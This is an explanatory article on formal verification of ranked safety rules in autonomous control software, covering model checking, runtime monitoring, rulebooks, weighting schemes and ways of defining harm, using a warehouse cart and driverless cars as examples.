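# Formally verifying priority-ordered safety rules in autonomous control software

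## Control software, safety rules and the two ways of checking them

Robots, driverless cars and pilotless aircraft carry software that chooses their actions. Designers often give this software several safety rules in order of importance, so that the machine may break a lower rule only to keep a higher one. Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to check whether the software follows its rules. Engineers can do this before a machine goes into service, by analysing a description of it, and again while it works, by comparing its behaviour with the rules.

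The best-known ordered rules come from fiction. In the short story "Runaround" (1942), Isaac Asimov set out three laws for robots. Under the first, a robot may not injure a human being or, "through inaction", allow one to come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Under the third, it must protect its own existence as far as the other two laws permit. Asimov used the laws to create plots, and in many of the stories a robot follows them with a result nobody expected. Researchers have since verified a robot that uses a version of the laws, though the laws are not an engineering standard. They are useful for practice because their order is explicit and the first law combines two requirements that behave very differently under checking.

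Most of what follows uses a simpler example, a cart that carries boxes around a warehouse. Staff send it orders to move. Its main rule is that it must not hit people, even when ordered to move.

### Inside the controller

The controller is the software that turns sensor data and goals into a machine's actions. Autoware, an open-source system for driverless vehicles, has a typical layout. In Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, laser scanners, cameras and radar feed a perception component, which detects objects, tracks them and predicts where they will go. Planning combines those predictions with a map and the vehicle's position to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. A control component then computes the commands that make the vehicle follow the trajectory. The decision layer, which in Autoware is part of planning, chooses among candidate actions or plans. On the warehouse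 cart, perception might detect a person three metres ahead, and prediction might place that person in the cart's aisle a second later. The decision layer then chooses whether to drive on or stop, and motion control sets the wheel speeds.

The decision layer receives an order to move as a goal. The rule against hitting people belongs in the same layer, as a test that every plan must pass whatever the order was. Autoware's 2026 design, *Architecture 2.0*, provides for such tests. One or more generators propose trajectories, and a selector checks every proposal at a safety gate before ranking those that pass. According to Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface*, the gate's built-in checks cover vehicle limits, map boundaries that the vehicle must not cross, traffic lights and crosswalks. Because the gate comes before the ranking, speed or comfort cannot compensate for a failed check, so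 the design already has a simple priority order. However, release 2.0.0 does not launch the selector. It runs one generator at a time and passes a single trajectory to a separate validator, so claims about the gate may not apply to a vehicle running that release.

Designers can also enforce the rule at a lower level, just before commands reach the wheels. Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, part of an open-source navigation package for robots, filters the velocity commands leaving the navigation software. It uses sensor data directly, bypassing the planners. If more than a set number of obstacle points fall inside a zone around the robot, the filter replaces the command with a stop. If several zones trigger at once, it applies the strictest response. An order to move cannot bypass the filter, because the order affects the wheels only through those commands. According to the documentation, the filter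 has no hard real-time safety certification. It also cannot distinguish a worker from a pallet, since both appear as obstacle points, so it cannot, for instance, leave more room for the worker.

A rule about people needs a predicate, a condition that is true or false of a state, such as "a person is within two metres". Perception supplies the predicate's value, and perception can be wrong. Fisher, Dennis and Webster based their approach on this in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a 2013 review article. They proposed verifying the decision layer's choices given its beliefs, meaning the information it has stored about the world. Continuous motion control would be checked by mathematical analysis and simulation, and the hardware by real-world tests. In one example, they verified that whenever a robot searching rubble for survivors believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has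 found a human or that the area is empty. This result holds even if the sensors miss a survivor. Concluding that the area is actually empty requires the further assumption that the sensors detect people accurately, which has to be supported by other means.

Some newer controllers use a single neural network to turn sensor data into a trajectory. They have no separate signal for "person within two metres" that a rule could refer to. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* gives this lack of explicit scene information as a reason such networks are hard to debug and validate. Its roadmap describes a "safety guardian" that would compare the network's output with independent perception.

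### Searching every run of a model

Before anyone can check the cart, the rule has to become a specification, a precise statement of what the controller must and must not do. The usual language is temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (written □) and "eventually" (written ◇) to ordinary logic. Pnueli (1977) brought it to the study of programs. The cart's rule becomes

□ ¬(moving ∧ near)

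or in words: always, it is not the case that the cart is moving while a person is within two metres.

Model checking automatically searches every possible run of a finite model to see whether a property like this one always holds. In *Turing Lecture*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis trace the method to papers they published in 1981, Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis independently in France. Here is a five-state model of the cart.

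| State | Moving? | Person within 2 m? | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | no | no | An order arrives → Driving; a person walks up → Holding |
| Driving | yes | no | The cart arrives → Parked; a person comes within 5 m → Slowing |
| Slowing | yes | no | The person leaves → Driving; the person comes closer and the cart stops → Holding |
| Holding | no | yes | The person leaves → Parked; an order arrives → Pushing |
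| Pushing | yes | yes | The cart stops → Holding |

The model checker starts at Parked and follows the arrows. It reaches Driving and Holding in one step. From Driving it reaches Slowing, and from Holding it reaches Pushing, where the cart is moving and a person is near. The property therefore fails, and the tool prints the run from Parked to Holding to Pushing, which is called a counterexample. In this run, a worker walks up to the parked cart, somebody sends an order, and the cart sets off. The code that handles new orders evidently doesn't check for people nearby.

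Suppose the programmer adds the test, so that an order no longer leads from Holding to Pushing. The tool searches again until it finds no new states. It reaches only Parked, Driving, Slowing and Holding, and none of them breaks the rule. The result covers runs of any length, including endless ones, because every run stays within those four states.

Real models are far bigger. Ten independent yes-or-no predicates give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give over a billion. Engineers call this growth state explosion, and it forces them to leave details out of their models. Theorem proving avoids enumerating the states. A person derives the property from a mathematical description of the system, usually with software that automates or checks the steps. This method can handle infinitely many states, such as every possible speed of the cart, but Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous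 Systems*, judges it harder to learn and its results harder to explain to outsiders.

Verification checks whether the cart satisfies its specification, and the repaired cart now does. Validation checks whether the specification is what people wanted. Luckcuck quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm, who expressed the distinction as two questions, "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. The cart passes verification, but its rule fails validation. If the cart comes to rest with a wheel on somebody's foot, the rule forbids it to roll off, because the person is within two metres and cannot leave. Model checking against that rule will not report a fault.

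### Watching one run of the machine

Runtime verification starts from the machine itself. While the cart works, its software records a trace, the sequence of states in that run, and a program called a monitor compares the trace with the specification. Take a trace of the repaired cart, with one state per second:

- 0 s: standing, nearest person at 9 m
- 1 s: driving, nearest person at 8 m
- 2 s: driving, nearest person at 7 m
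- 3 s: driving, nearest person at 1.5 m
- 4 s: standing, nearest person at 1.2 m

The monitor reports nothing for the first three states. At 3 s, "moving" and "near" are both true, so it reports a violation, which the stop one second later does not cancel.

The cart had passed model checking. In the model, everyone who approaches a driving cart first passes through the five-metre zone, and the cart always stops before the gap shrinks to two metres. That assumption failed in the warehouse when a worker stepped out from behind a rack. The model checker's result is still correct for the model. Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models and the world the "reality gap", and lists helping to bridge it among the main benefits of runtime verification.

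The opposite failure is also possible. If the original, faulty cart works for a month in which nobody sends an order while a person stands beside it, every trace will be clean even though the fault is still there. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, describe the difference in terms of sets. Model checking tests whether all the runs of a model are in the set of permitted runs, while runtime verification tests whether one observed run is. Runtime verification covers only what has happened so far, but it usually takes less computation and needs no model of the machine, so engineers can use it on purchased software whose source code they have never seen.

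For that reason Leucker and Schallhart argue for three verdicts instead of two. A monitor should report "false" only when no continuation of the trace could satisfy the property, and "true" only when every continuation would. Otherwise it should report "inconclusive". Even after the cart has run for a month without a violation, the verdict is "inconclusive", because one could occur in the next second. Runtime verification in this strict sense only observes the machine. A program that changes the machine's actions, as Nav2's filter does, performs runtime enforcement.

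Published research concentrates on models. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found model checking in 130, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18. Ninety papers stated their properties in ordinary temporal logic, and 21 more used a probabilistic version. The search terms included the names of all three methods, so the counts are a poor guide to how these methods compare with ones not named in the search. The review also reports that work on runtime verification has grown substantially since 2013, and that 31 of the papers combined different methods.

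### Safety and liveness

Whether a trace can ever settle if a property holds depends on the kind of property. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "Safety" in this technical sense has no special connection with danger to people. "The cart never leaves the building" is a safety property even if the street outside is harmless.

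In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider made the distinction between safety and liveness precise. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the run stops, and a property as a set of runs. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch with no continuation in P, so the violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing later can repair it. P is a liveness property if every finite stretch has at least one continuation in P. A finite trace can therefore show that a machine has broken a safety property, but not that it has broken a liveness property.

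The cart's rule about people is a safety property, and the trace above violated it at 3 s. "A parked cart with an order eventually sets off" is a liveness property. No finite trace can refute it, because a cart that has stood still for three hours may still leave in the fourth. A model checker can refute it on the five-state model, where people may repeatedly walk up to the cart and leave, moving it from Parked to Holding and back. Because this run returns to a state it has already visited, the loop can repeat forever. This argument doesn't work for a monitor because, as Leucker and Schallhart point out, a trace usually records only a few of the real system's variables, and two moments that look identical in the trace may differ in ways that matter.

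Many requirements mix the two kinds. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L be the set of all runs except those in S but outside P. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because if some finite beginning of a run had no continuation in L, all its continuations would lie in S but outside P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P. A verifier can therefore split a requirement and treat the parts separately. To prove safety, the verifier shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. Proving liveness typically involves showing that some quantity keeps shrinking and cannot shrink for ever.

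Asimov's first law splits roughly along this line. "May not injure" is a safety property because once a trace contains an injury that the robot inflicted, nothing the robot does later can remove it. Defining injury is a hard problem of its own, but given a predicate for it, a monitor can watch for violations and a model checker can search for them.

The inaction clause is harder. Read as a duty to help, it becomes "whenever a person is in danger, the robot eventually helps", or □(danger → ◇help). No finite trace can refute or confirm this, because a robot that has done nothing so far might still act, and another person may get into danger tomorrow. Adding a deadline, such as "helps within five seconds", makes it a safety property, because five seconds of danger without help show a violation. Somebody has to choose the deadline, and a sensible choice depends on a forecast of the harm, since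 a worker in the path of a reversing truck may have one second and a worker locked in a cold store may have an hour.

One could instead read the inaction clause as "no person comes to harm that the robot could have prevented". The trace will show the harm but not whether the robot could have prevented it, since that depends on runs that never took place. To establish this, a verifier needs a model of what the robot might have done and what would have followed. The model also has to cover far more of the world. For "may not injure" it can concentrate on the cart and the people it might hit, but for the inaction clause it must also include trucks, unstable shelves and whatever else in the building might hurt someone.

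The inaction clause also means that stopping is not always safe. A cart that never moves cannot run into anyone, and Nav2's filter relies on this when it responds to a threat by stopping. But a robot with a duty to prevent harm can violate that duty by standing still. Asimov removed the clause from some robots' first law in a later story, "Little Lost Robot". A character points out that such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. An engineer who leaves the clause out must decide whether letting go already counts as injuring.

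## Writing rules in order of priority

A warehouse cart must not hit people or damage goods, must stay in its marked aisle and should arrive on time. When a box falls into the aisle and every plan breaks at least one of these rules, the controller needs priorities to choose which rule to break. Designers can write the priorities into the rules as exception clauses, such as "obey orders unless a person is near", or keep the rules separate and rank them. Researchers on driverless vehicles often rank rules with a structure called a rulebook.

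*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced rulebooks, which were developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome follows the rule and increases with the severity of the violation. An outcome is a whole course of events, including the movements of everyone around the vehicle.

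### Scoring a rule that has been broken

The simplest way to score a rule is 0 if the car keeps it and 1 if the car breaks it. Censi and colleagues use a 45 km/h speed limit to show the problem with this score. Once a car has briefly exceeded the limit, perhaps to avoid a collision, its score is 1 whatever it does next. Slowing down can't improve that score, so a lower-priority rule about arriving quickly favors continuing to speed.

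They suggest scoring speeding by the time spent above the limit, or by that time multiplied by the largest excess. The two scores can rank the same cars differently. If the limit is 45 km/h, a car that overtakes at 100 km/h for two seconds does better on time alone than one that overtakes at 50 km/h for ten seconds. Multiplying by the excess gives the first car 2 × 55 = 110 and the second 10 × 5 = 50, so the slower car does better. For collisions with people, they propose scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can no longer avoid a crash still brakes.

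The cart that came to rest on somebody's foot had a rule that lacked this kind of guidance. "Never move while a person is within two metres" required it to stay there. If the cart instead had to minimise a score equal to the number of seconds it pressed on a person, the best plan would be to roll off at once.

A score can also stop rising while the violation gets worse. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of driving tests built around rulebooks, includes a rule to stay within the drivable area. It scores violations by adding the area of the car that lies outside to the square of the car's distance from the road. With area alone, the score would stop rising once the whole car had left the road, and a car ten metres into a field would score the same as one just past the kerb. The distance term ensures that moving back towards the road lowers the score from anywhere.

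### From ranked rules to ranked outcomes

The priority order in a rulebook is a preorder, so one rule can rank above another, two rules can have equal rank, or two rules can be unranked against each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each: avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly, staying in the drivable area ranks equal with respecting lane direction, and the safety of property is unranked against the safety of animals.

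The ranking of rules produces a ranking of outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). Wherever x does worse than y on a rule, it must do better on a more important one. If x is at least as good as y but not vice versa, x is strictly better. Censi and colleagues prove that this relation is transitive, so it can never rank x above y, y above z and z above x. When every rule ranks strictly above or below every other, the relation becomes the lexicographic order, which compares outcomes by the most important rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties.

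Their worked example is a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible trajectories. Trajectory a ends behind the obstacle. Trajectory b squeezes past without leaving the lane. Trajectories c and d both cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room, but d is longer.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
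| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage is the top rule and path length the bottom one. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, unranked against each other.

Trajectories b, c and d are all better than a. Each is longer than a, and c and d also break the lane rule, but a breaks the blockage rule, which outranks both the lane rule and length. Trajectories c and d differ only in length, and c is better because it is shorter.

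Trajectories b and c are unranked because neither is at least as good as the other. Trajectory b does worse on clearance, and only a better score on a higher-priority rule could make up for that. The only such rule is blockage, where both score 0. Trajectory c does worse on lane keeping, and blockage is again the only rule above it. Trajectory b is shorter, but path length ranks too low to make up for poor clearance. Trajectories b and d are unranked by the same argument.

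Adding one priority settles the order of both pairs. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order from best to worst is c, d, b, a, and if lane keeping ranks higher, it is b, c, d, a. In planning tests for nuTonomy's research car, reported in 2019, reversing this priority moved the planned path from inside the lane to across the boundary.

Until somebody adds the priority, the car may follow either b or c and still comply with the rulebook. Censi and colleagues intend this freedom so that a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers. This freedom also limits what anyone can verify. The natural property to check is that no available plan was strictly better than the chosen one, but two cars that pass this check may steer around the same obstacle differently.

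### Changing a rulebook without undoing it

As designers add rules to a rulebook and settle open questions, they need to know which changes are safe. Censi and colleagues define three operations. Priority refinement adds a ranking between rules, as in the obstacle example. Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, using a formula that rises whenever any of the original scores rises, such as a sum with positive weights. Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that if one outcome was strictly better than another before any of these operations, it still is afterwards, though outcomes that were unranked or tied may acquire a ranking.

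Adding a rule anywhere except at the bottom can reverse existing rankings. Suppose the obstacle is a school bus, and a new top rule forbids passing one while children get off. Trajectories b, c and d all break it, so a goes from worst to best. The same paper suggests that every country could use one base rulebook and add local rules. But most traffic laws should outrank comfort, so a local law would usually go in the middle, and whoever inserts it has to recheck every comparison that the rules beneath it used to decide.

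It is safer to rank the pairs of rules that a rulebook leaves unranked. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, relies on the result that any rulebook can be refined into a total order, which ranks every pair and keeps all the original preferences. A plan that is optimal under the total order is also optimal under the original rulebook. A manufacturer can therefore complete a regulator's partial rulebook, and a proof that the car follows the completed version also proves that it follows the regulator's.

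Splitting a rule, which is not one of the three operations, can reverse the planner's choice. In another of the 2019 tests, the planner was driving at 9.5 m/s when it received false data showing two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. It could not stop in time. With one collision rule, scored by speed at impact, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake. Censi and colleagues then split the rule into one against collisions that would be the car's fault and, below it, one against collisions that others cause. The planner now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was travelling the wrong way, which made the impact faster but not the car's fault. They argue that engineers should not make such choices alone, and that regulations should set priorities concerning safety and liability after a public debate.

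### Strict priority or weights

Many planners multiply each rule's violation score by a weight, add the results and choose the plan with the lowest total, rather than comparing outcomes rule by rule. This is attractive because it is faster, needing only one optimisation. A strict order with L priority levels normally needs L + 1, one for each level and one for performance. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) consider this too slow for a controller that decides 10 to 100 times a second.

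If each rule is simply kept or broken, suitable weights reproduce the strict order exactly. Give the cart's four rules these weights:

| Rule | Weight if broken |
|---|---|
| Do not hit people | 8 |
| Do not damage goods | 4 |
| Stay in the marked aisle | 2 |
| Arrive on time | 1 |

A plan that breaks all three lower rules totals 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which is less than the 8 for hitting a person. Likewise, 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. The sixteen combinations of kept and broken rules therefore have different totals, from 0 to 15, in the same sequence as the strict order. Written as four-digit binary numbers, the totals have one digit per rule, so comparing them from the left is a lexicographic comparison. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would fail, because damaging goods and leaving the aisle would total 5, more than the 4 for hitting a person.

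Chang and colleagues grade failures by giving each rule a weight of 2 to the power m, where m is the number of rules below it. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses a similar scheme for planning. Each rule has a step function that shows whether the rule is kept or broken, and this is multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with the rule's priority. The base is 2.01 in the paper's two-rule example. The paper also smooths the step functions so that gradient-based software can optimise the total.

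The scheme fails when scores can grow without limit. Suppose the upper rule counts the centimetres the cart intrudes into a worker's two-metre space, with weight 8, and the lower rule counts seconds of delay, with weight 1. One plan intrudes by 1 cm and arrives on time, for a total of 8. Another keeps its distance and arrives 9 seconds late, for a total of 9. The weighted sum selects the first plan, although strict priority requires the second. If the upper weight is raised to 1,000, the same error occurs at a delay of 1,001 seconds, and any other weight also fails at some longer delay.

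Fixed weights preserve the priority order if the lower-priority score has a maximum and the higher-priority score has a smallest step. If delays are at most 60 seconds and intrusions are measured in whole centimetres, a weight of 61 per centimetre is sufficient. Capping the delay without setting a smallest intrusion is not enough. Even with a weight of 1,000, an intrusion of a hundredth of a centimetre adds only 10 points and might avoid 60 points of delay.

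The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function can turn pairs of real numbers into single real numbers that preserve their lexicographic order. Suppose such a function existed. For each intrusion s, it would give one value to "s, no delay" and a larger one to "s, one second late", with a gap between them. The gaps for different values of s could not overlap, because every plan with a smaller intrusion ranks ahead of every plan with a larger one. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are fewer fractions than real numbers. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) extends this theory to agents that make sequences of decisions, and gives a condition under which no single reward can express their preferences.

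In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues get round the theorem by increasing the ratio between the weights while the optimiser runs. For any two plans, a large enough ratio gives the strict ranking, but in general no finite ratio works for every pair.

However, a controller only needs the best plan for the present moment, not a ranking of every pair, and finite weights can sometimes find that plan. Suppose each metre the cart travels past a line improves its performance by 2 points. A penalty of 3 points per metre keeps it behind the line, as strict priority would, but a squared penalty lets it cross. If the cart goes g metres past the line, a squared penalty with weight w changes the total being minimised by wg² − 2g, which is lowest at g = 1/w. Even with w = 100, the best plan goes 1 cm too far, because a squared penalty hardly rises near zero. In a convex problem,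 every mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted and the scores are bowl-shaped. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that, in such problems, no finite weight on a squared penalty reproduces strict priority exactly when a rule limits the plan's performance.

They also calculated which weights would work with unsquared penalties, using simulated driving and three levels for safety, law and comfort. Engineers commonly separate such levels by large ratios, such as 100:10:1. In nine of eleven types of scenario, the calculated weights were close to equal, at 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1. In the other two, they were further apart than usual, at 168:1:1 and 1503:1:1. Where the calculation showed why the usual weights had failed, the comfort weight was too small compared with performance, at 10 when it needed to be about 89. No single set of weights matched strict priority at every sampled moment of any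 driving episode, so checking at one moment that a company's weights encode its priorities is poor evidence that they will at the next.

### When the top rule never ties

Strict priority has the opposite weakness. It rules out even a tiny loss on a higher-priority rule in exchange for a large gain on lower ones. Suppose a worker stands in a narrow aisle and no plan leaves the full two metres of clearance. Plan A passes at 1.500 metres and arrives on time, while plan B passes at 1.501 metres, crushes a pallet of goods and arrives late. Strict priority selects plan B because it leaves one more millimetre of clearance.

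Lower rules matter only when plans tie on the higher ones, and continuous scores almost never tie. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, considered equal scores so unlikely that they left them out of their method. The important exception is a tie at zero, the score of every plan that fully keeps a rule. Lower rules therefore have almost no effect when no plan can keep a higher rule, or when the higher rule is something like "minimise risk", which no plan ever satisfies completely.

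Xiao and colleagues used ordered rules to grade trajectories after the event. A trajectory failed if their optimiser could find even a slightly better one. They warned that this could fail too large a share of trajectories, and suggested adding a "provisional pass". More recent work has changed the method of comparison instead.

Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks set a threshold for each rule and replace the rule's risk with max(risk − threshold, 0), so all plans below the threshold tie and the next rule decides. With known outcomes, the same formula works on violation scores. If plans A and B fall short of the required two metres by 50 and 49.9 cm, they tie under a threshold of 60 cm, and plan A wins because it leaves the goods undamaged. The order still has no cycles because the replacement happens before any comparison. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error,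 *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to quantities that should be large, treating all values above the threshold as equal.

Someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice can determine what the machine does. In Wongpiromsarn's main example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. It can brake hard to a stop, or keep its speed and move one metre out of its lane. Neither option would hit anyone, even if a pedestrian stepped into the road. Lane keeping ranks above traffic flow and comfort. If the lane threshold is below one metre, the swerve breaks the lane rule, so braking is better. If the threshold is one metre or more, the swerve satisfies the rule and is better, because braking holds up traffic and jolts the passengers.

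A threshold also removes any reason to do better than it requires, even when doing better would not worsen any other score. Nor does it help in an emergency where no plan meets it. The planner then minimises the risk itself, as Wongpiromsarn's control algorithm does explicitly. This makes the scores continuous again, so a difference of one millimetre on a higher-priority rule can again outweigh a pallet.

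Slack is measured from the best available plan instead of from a fixed number. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it level by level: keep every option within ε of the best on the top rule, then among those keep every option within the next allowance on the second rule, and so on. Slack therefore still works when every plan is bad. Its cost is that the result depends on which plans are on offer. Take an allowance of 10 cm and three plans:

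| Plan | Intrusion on the worker's space | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 cm | 20 s |
| Y | 6 cm | 10 s |
| Z | 12 cm | 0 s |

The best intrusion is 0 cm, so X and Y pass the first step, and the cart chooses Y because it has the shorter delay. If the planner never generates X, the best intrusion is 6 cm, so Y and Z pass and the cart chooses Z. Removing a plan that the cart would not have chosen has doubled the intrusion. To check such a decision later, an investigator needs a record of all the candidates as well as the chosen plan.

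Comparing the plans two at a time with the same allowance is worse. Y beats X and Z beats Y because the intrusions in each pair are within 10 cm of each other, so the plan with less delay wins. But X beats Z because their intrusions differ by 12 cm and X's is smaller. No plan is best, so a controller that keeps replacing its current plan with a better one could cycle through all three indefinitely.

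Designers can also group rules and allow trade-offs within a group. Xiao and colleagues put every rule in a class of equally important rules and rank the classes in a strict order. They compare two trajectories whose worst breaches fall in the same class by the highest score each has in that class, and the lower score is better. In their example, lane keeping and the speed limit share a class, so a trajectory whose highest score there is 0.1 is better than one whose highest score is 0.4.

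If plan A's clearance and damage rules were in the same group, a millimetre of clearance would no longer decide which plan is chosen. But the designer would have to say how much damage equals how much clearance, which is the judgement that strict priority was meant to avoid. Xiao and colleagues set this exchange rate implicitly by putting all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, while a weighted sum within the group sets it explicitly. When Censi and colleagues merged a rule about late lane changes with one about sharp turning, the planned path depended on the weight they chose. Grouping also does not solve the tie problem between groups, since a tiny gain for a higher group still overrides everything in the groups below.

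The other reason to group rules is that there can be so many. In 2019, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. Published rulebooks remain far smaller. Hajieghrary and colleagues simulated one with 25 rules in 2026, and their planner controlled 13 of them. Chang and colleagues formalised 19 rules, which have more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders.

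Nobody can review that many, so Chang and colleagues define a hierarchical rulebook, in which the priority order ranks groups of rules. Every rule in a higher-ranked group takes precedence over every rule in a lower-ranked one, and each group contains its own small rulebook. Their 19 rules form seven groups, from safety-critical rules to passenger comfort. Their default order agreed with human preferences in about four out of five comparisons.

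With so few groups, designers can also change the order to suit the situation. They might rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road for an ambulance on duty, or move the rules about keeping extra distance higher for a car with weak brakes. But each order is a separate specification, and so is the condition for switching between them. If the software wrongly classifies a car as being on an emergency call, the car could follow the ambulance's order perfectly while driving against the traffic.

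## Defining harm so that a program can check it

"Do not harm people" can be the top rule in a priority order only if software can compute whether an action harms someone, and preferably how badly. The definitions that are easiest to measure miss much of what people mean by harm. For example, a force sensor cannot detect whether a worker would have been better off if the robot had acted differently.

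The definitions disagree even on whether a warehouse cart harms a worker in the following accident. The cart hits the worker and breaks the worker's leg, but it also pushes the worker out of the path of a reversing forklift, which would have broken the same leg a second later.

### Energy, distance and force

Censi and colleagues scored collisions by the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies. If two bodies move together after a collision, the energy that deforms them is ½μv², where v is their closing speed, μ is m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), and m₁ and m₂ are their masses. When a 200 kg cart hits a 75 kg worker, this energy is about 61 joules at 1.5 m/s and four times as much at 3 m/s.

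Energy alone does not show where or how the blow lands. The same 61 joules may bruise a thigh if a padded bumper hits it, or cut it open if a metal corner does. A cart that rolls slowly onto someone's foot has almost no kinetic energy but can still crush the foot. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) makes the measure more specific by using pig tissue to set energy thresholds for the human hand and finger, including thresholds for shearing contact.

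Separation distance is simpler to monitor, and it gives a warning before contact. Suppose a cart moving at 1.5 m/s needs 0.2 seconds to react and 0.8 seconds to stop. It travels 0.3 metres before braking and 0.6 metres while braking. A worker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 metres in that second, so the gap must be at least 2.5 metres when the cart starts to react. But distance measures exposure to one hazard, not injury. A worker one metre from a slow cart may be safe, and if the cart hits a shelf, a falling box can injure someone ten metres away. Once the cart touches a person, the distance stays at zero even if the injury gets worse.

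Contact limits are more closely related to injury. The main standard for installing industrial robots, ISO 10218-2, added them in its 2025 edition. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), that edition absorbed an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and made the specification's method for limiting power and force a requirement. The table of pain thresholds for 29 body regions went into an informative annex, which gives guidance only. The standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, which clamps a body part so that it cannot recoil, from transient contact, which leaves it free to move away. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for broad surfaces such as a robot's arm. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) describes how to measure both pressure and force.

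A designer can turn a force limit into a speed limit. If a body region behaves like a spring of stiffness k, a force F stores F²/2k of energy in it. Setting this equal to the kinetic energy of the impact, ½μv², gives a maximum relative speed v of F/√(μk), where μ is the reduced mass of the robot and the body region. With an illustrative limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a reduced mass of 10 kg, the maximum speed is 0.56 m/s. A body region four times as stiff would halve that speed. For a pressure limit, the permitted force is the pressure multiplied by the contact area, so the permitted speed rises in proportion to the area.

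These limits describe pain rather than injury, and people differ in how much pain they feel. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review, describes newer experiments that distinguish the onset of pain from the most that people can tolerate and report statistical ranges for each body region instead of a single worst-case value. The limits also cover only contact, so they exclude a fall after a gentle push. ISO (2025) notes that the standard leaves out noise, even though noise can be a significant hazard.

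In the accident, the cart violates any reasonable limit on energy, distance or force, regardless of the forklift. A monitor could detect this from the trace. It would report the same violation even if the forklift had been about to kill the worker and the cart had saved the worker's life by hitting them.

### A first law for planning software

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to give planning software a version of Asimov's first law. Their planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, was meant for software agents that carried out tasks on computers. An agent told to free disk space might delete files that nobody had backed up. Weld and Etzioni let users list conditions that the agent should protect, because listing every harmful action in advance would be hopeless.

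"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" proposed two instructions. "Dont-disturb" forbids a plan from making a protected condition false at any step if it was true at the start. "Restore" lets the agent change a condition temporarily if it changes it back afterwards. For example, an agent might decompress a file to read it and then compress it again. The planner could check a candidate plan against both instructions using the listed effects of each action, without a numerical measure of harm.

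If "the worker is unhurt" is a protected condition, driving into the worker violates it, whatever the forklift would have done. But dont-disturb protects only conditions that are true at the start. If the worker already has a broken leg, the condition is false before the cart moves, so it does not protect against a second injury unless somebody has listed that separately. The cart also cannot violate the condition by standing still, because the check covers only changes that the agent's own actions make. This scheme defines harm precisely, but the definition includes only what the user has listed.

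### What would have happened otherwise

Philosophers' most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account, needs no such list. It counts an action as harmful to a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

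The agent performed action a in circumstances x, and the outcome was y. The utility U measures how good an outcome is for the affected person. The default action, such as doing nothing, is ā, and Y<sub>ā</sub> is the outcome it would have produced. The sum runs over every possible outcome y* of the default action. Each y* contributes the amount by which it would have left the person better off, or zero if it would have left them worse off, weighted by its probability given what actually happened.

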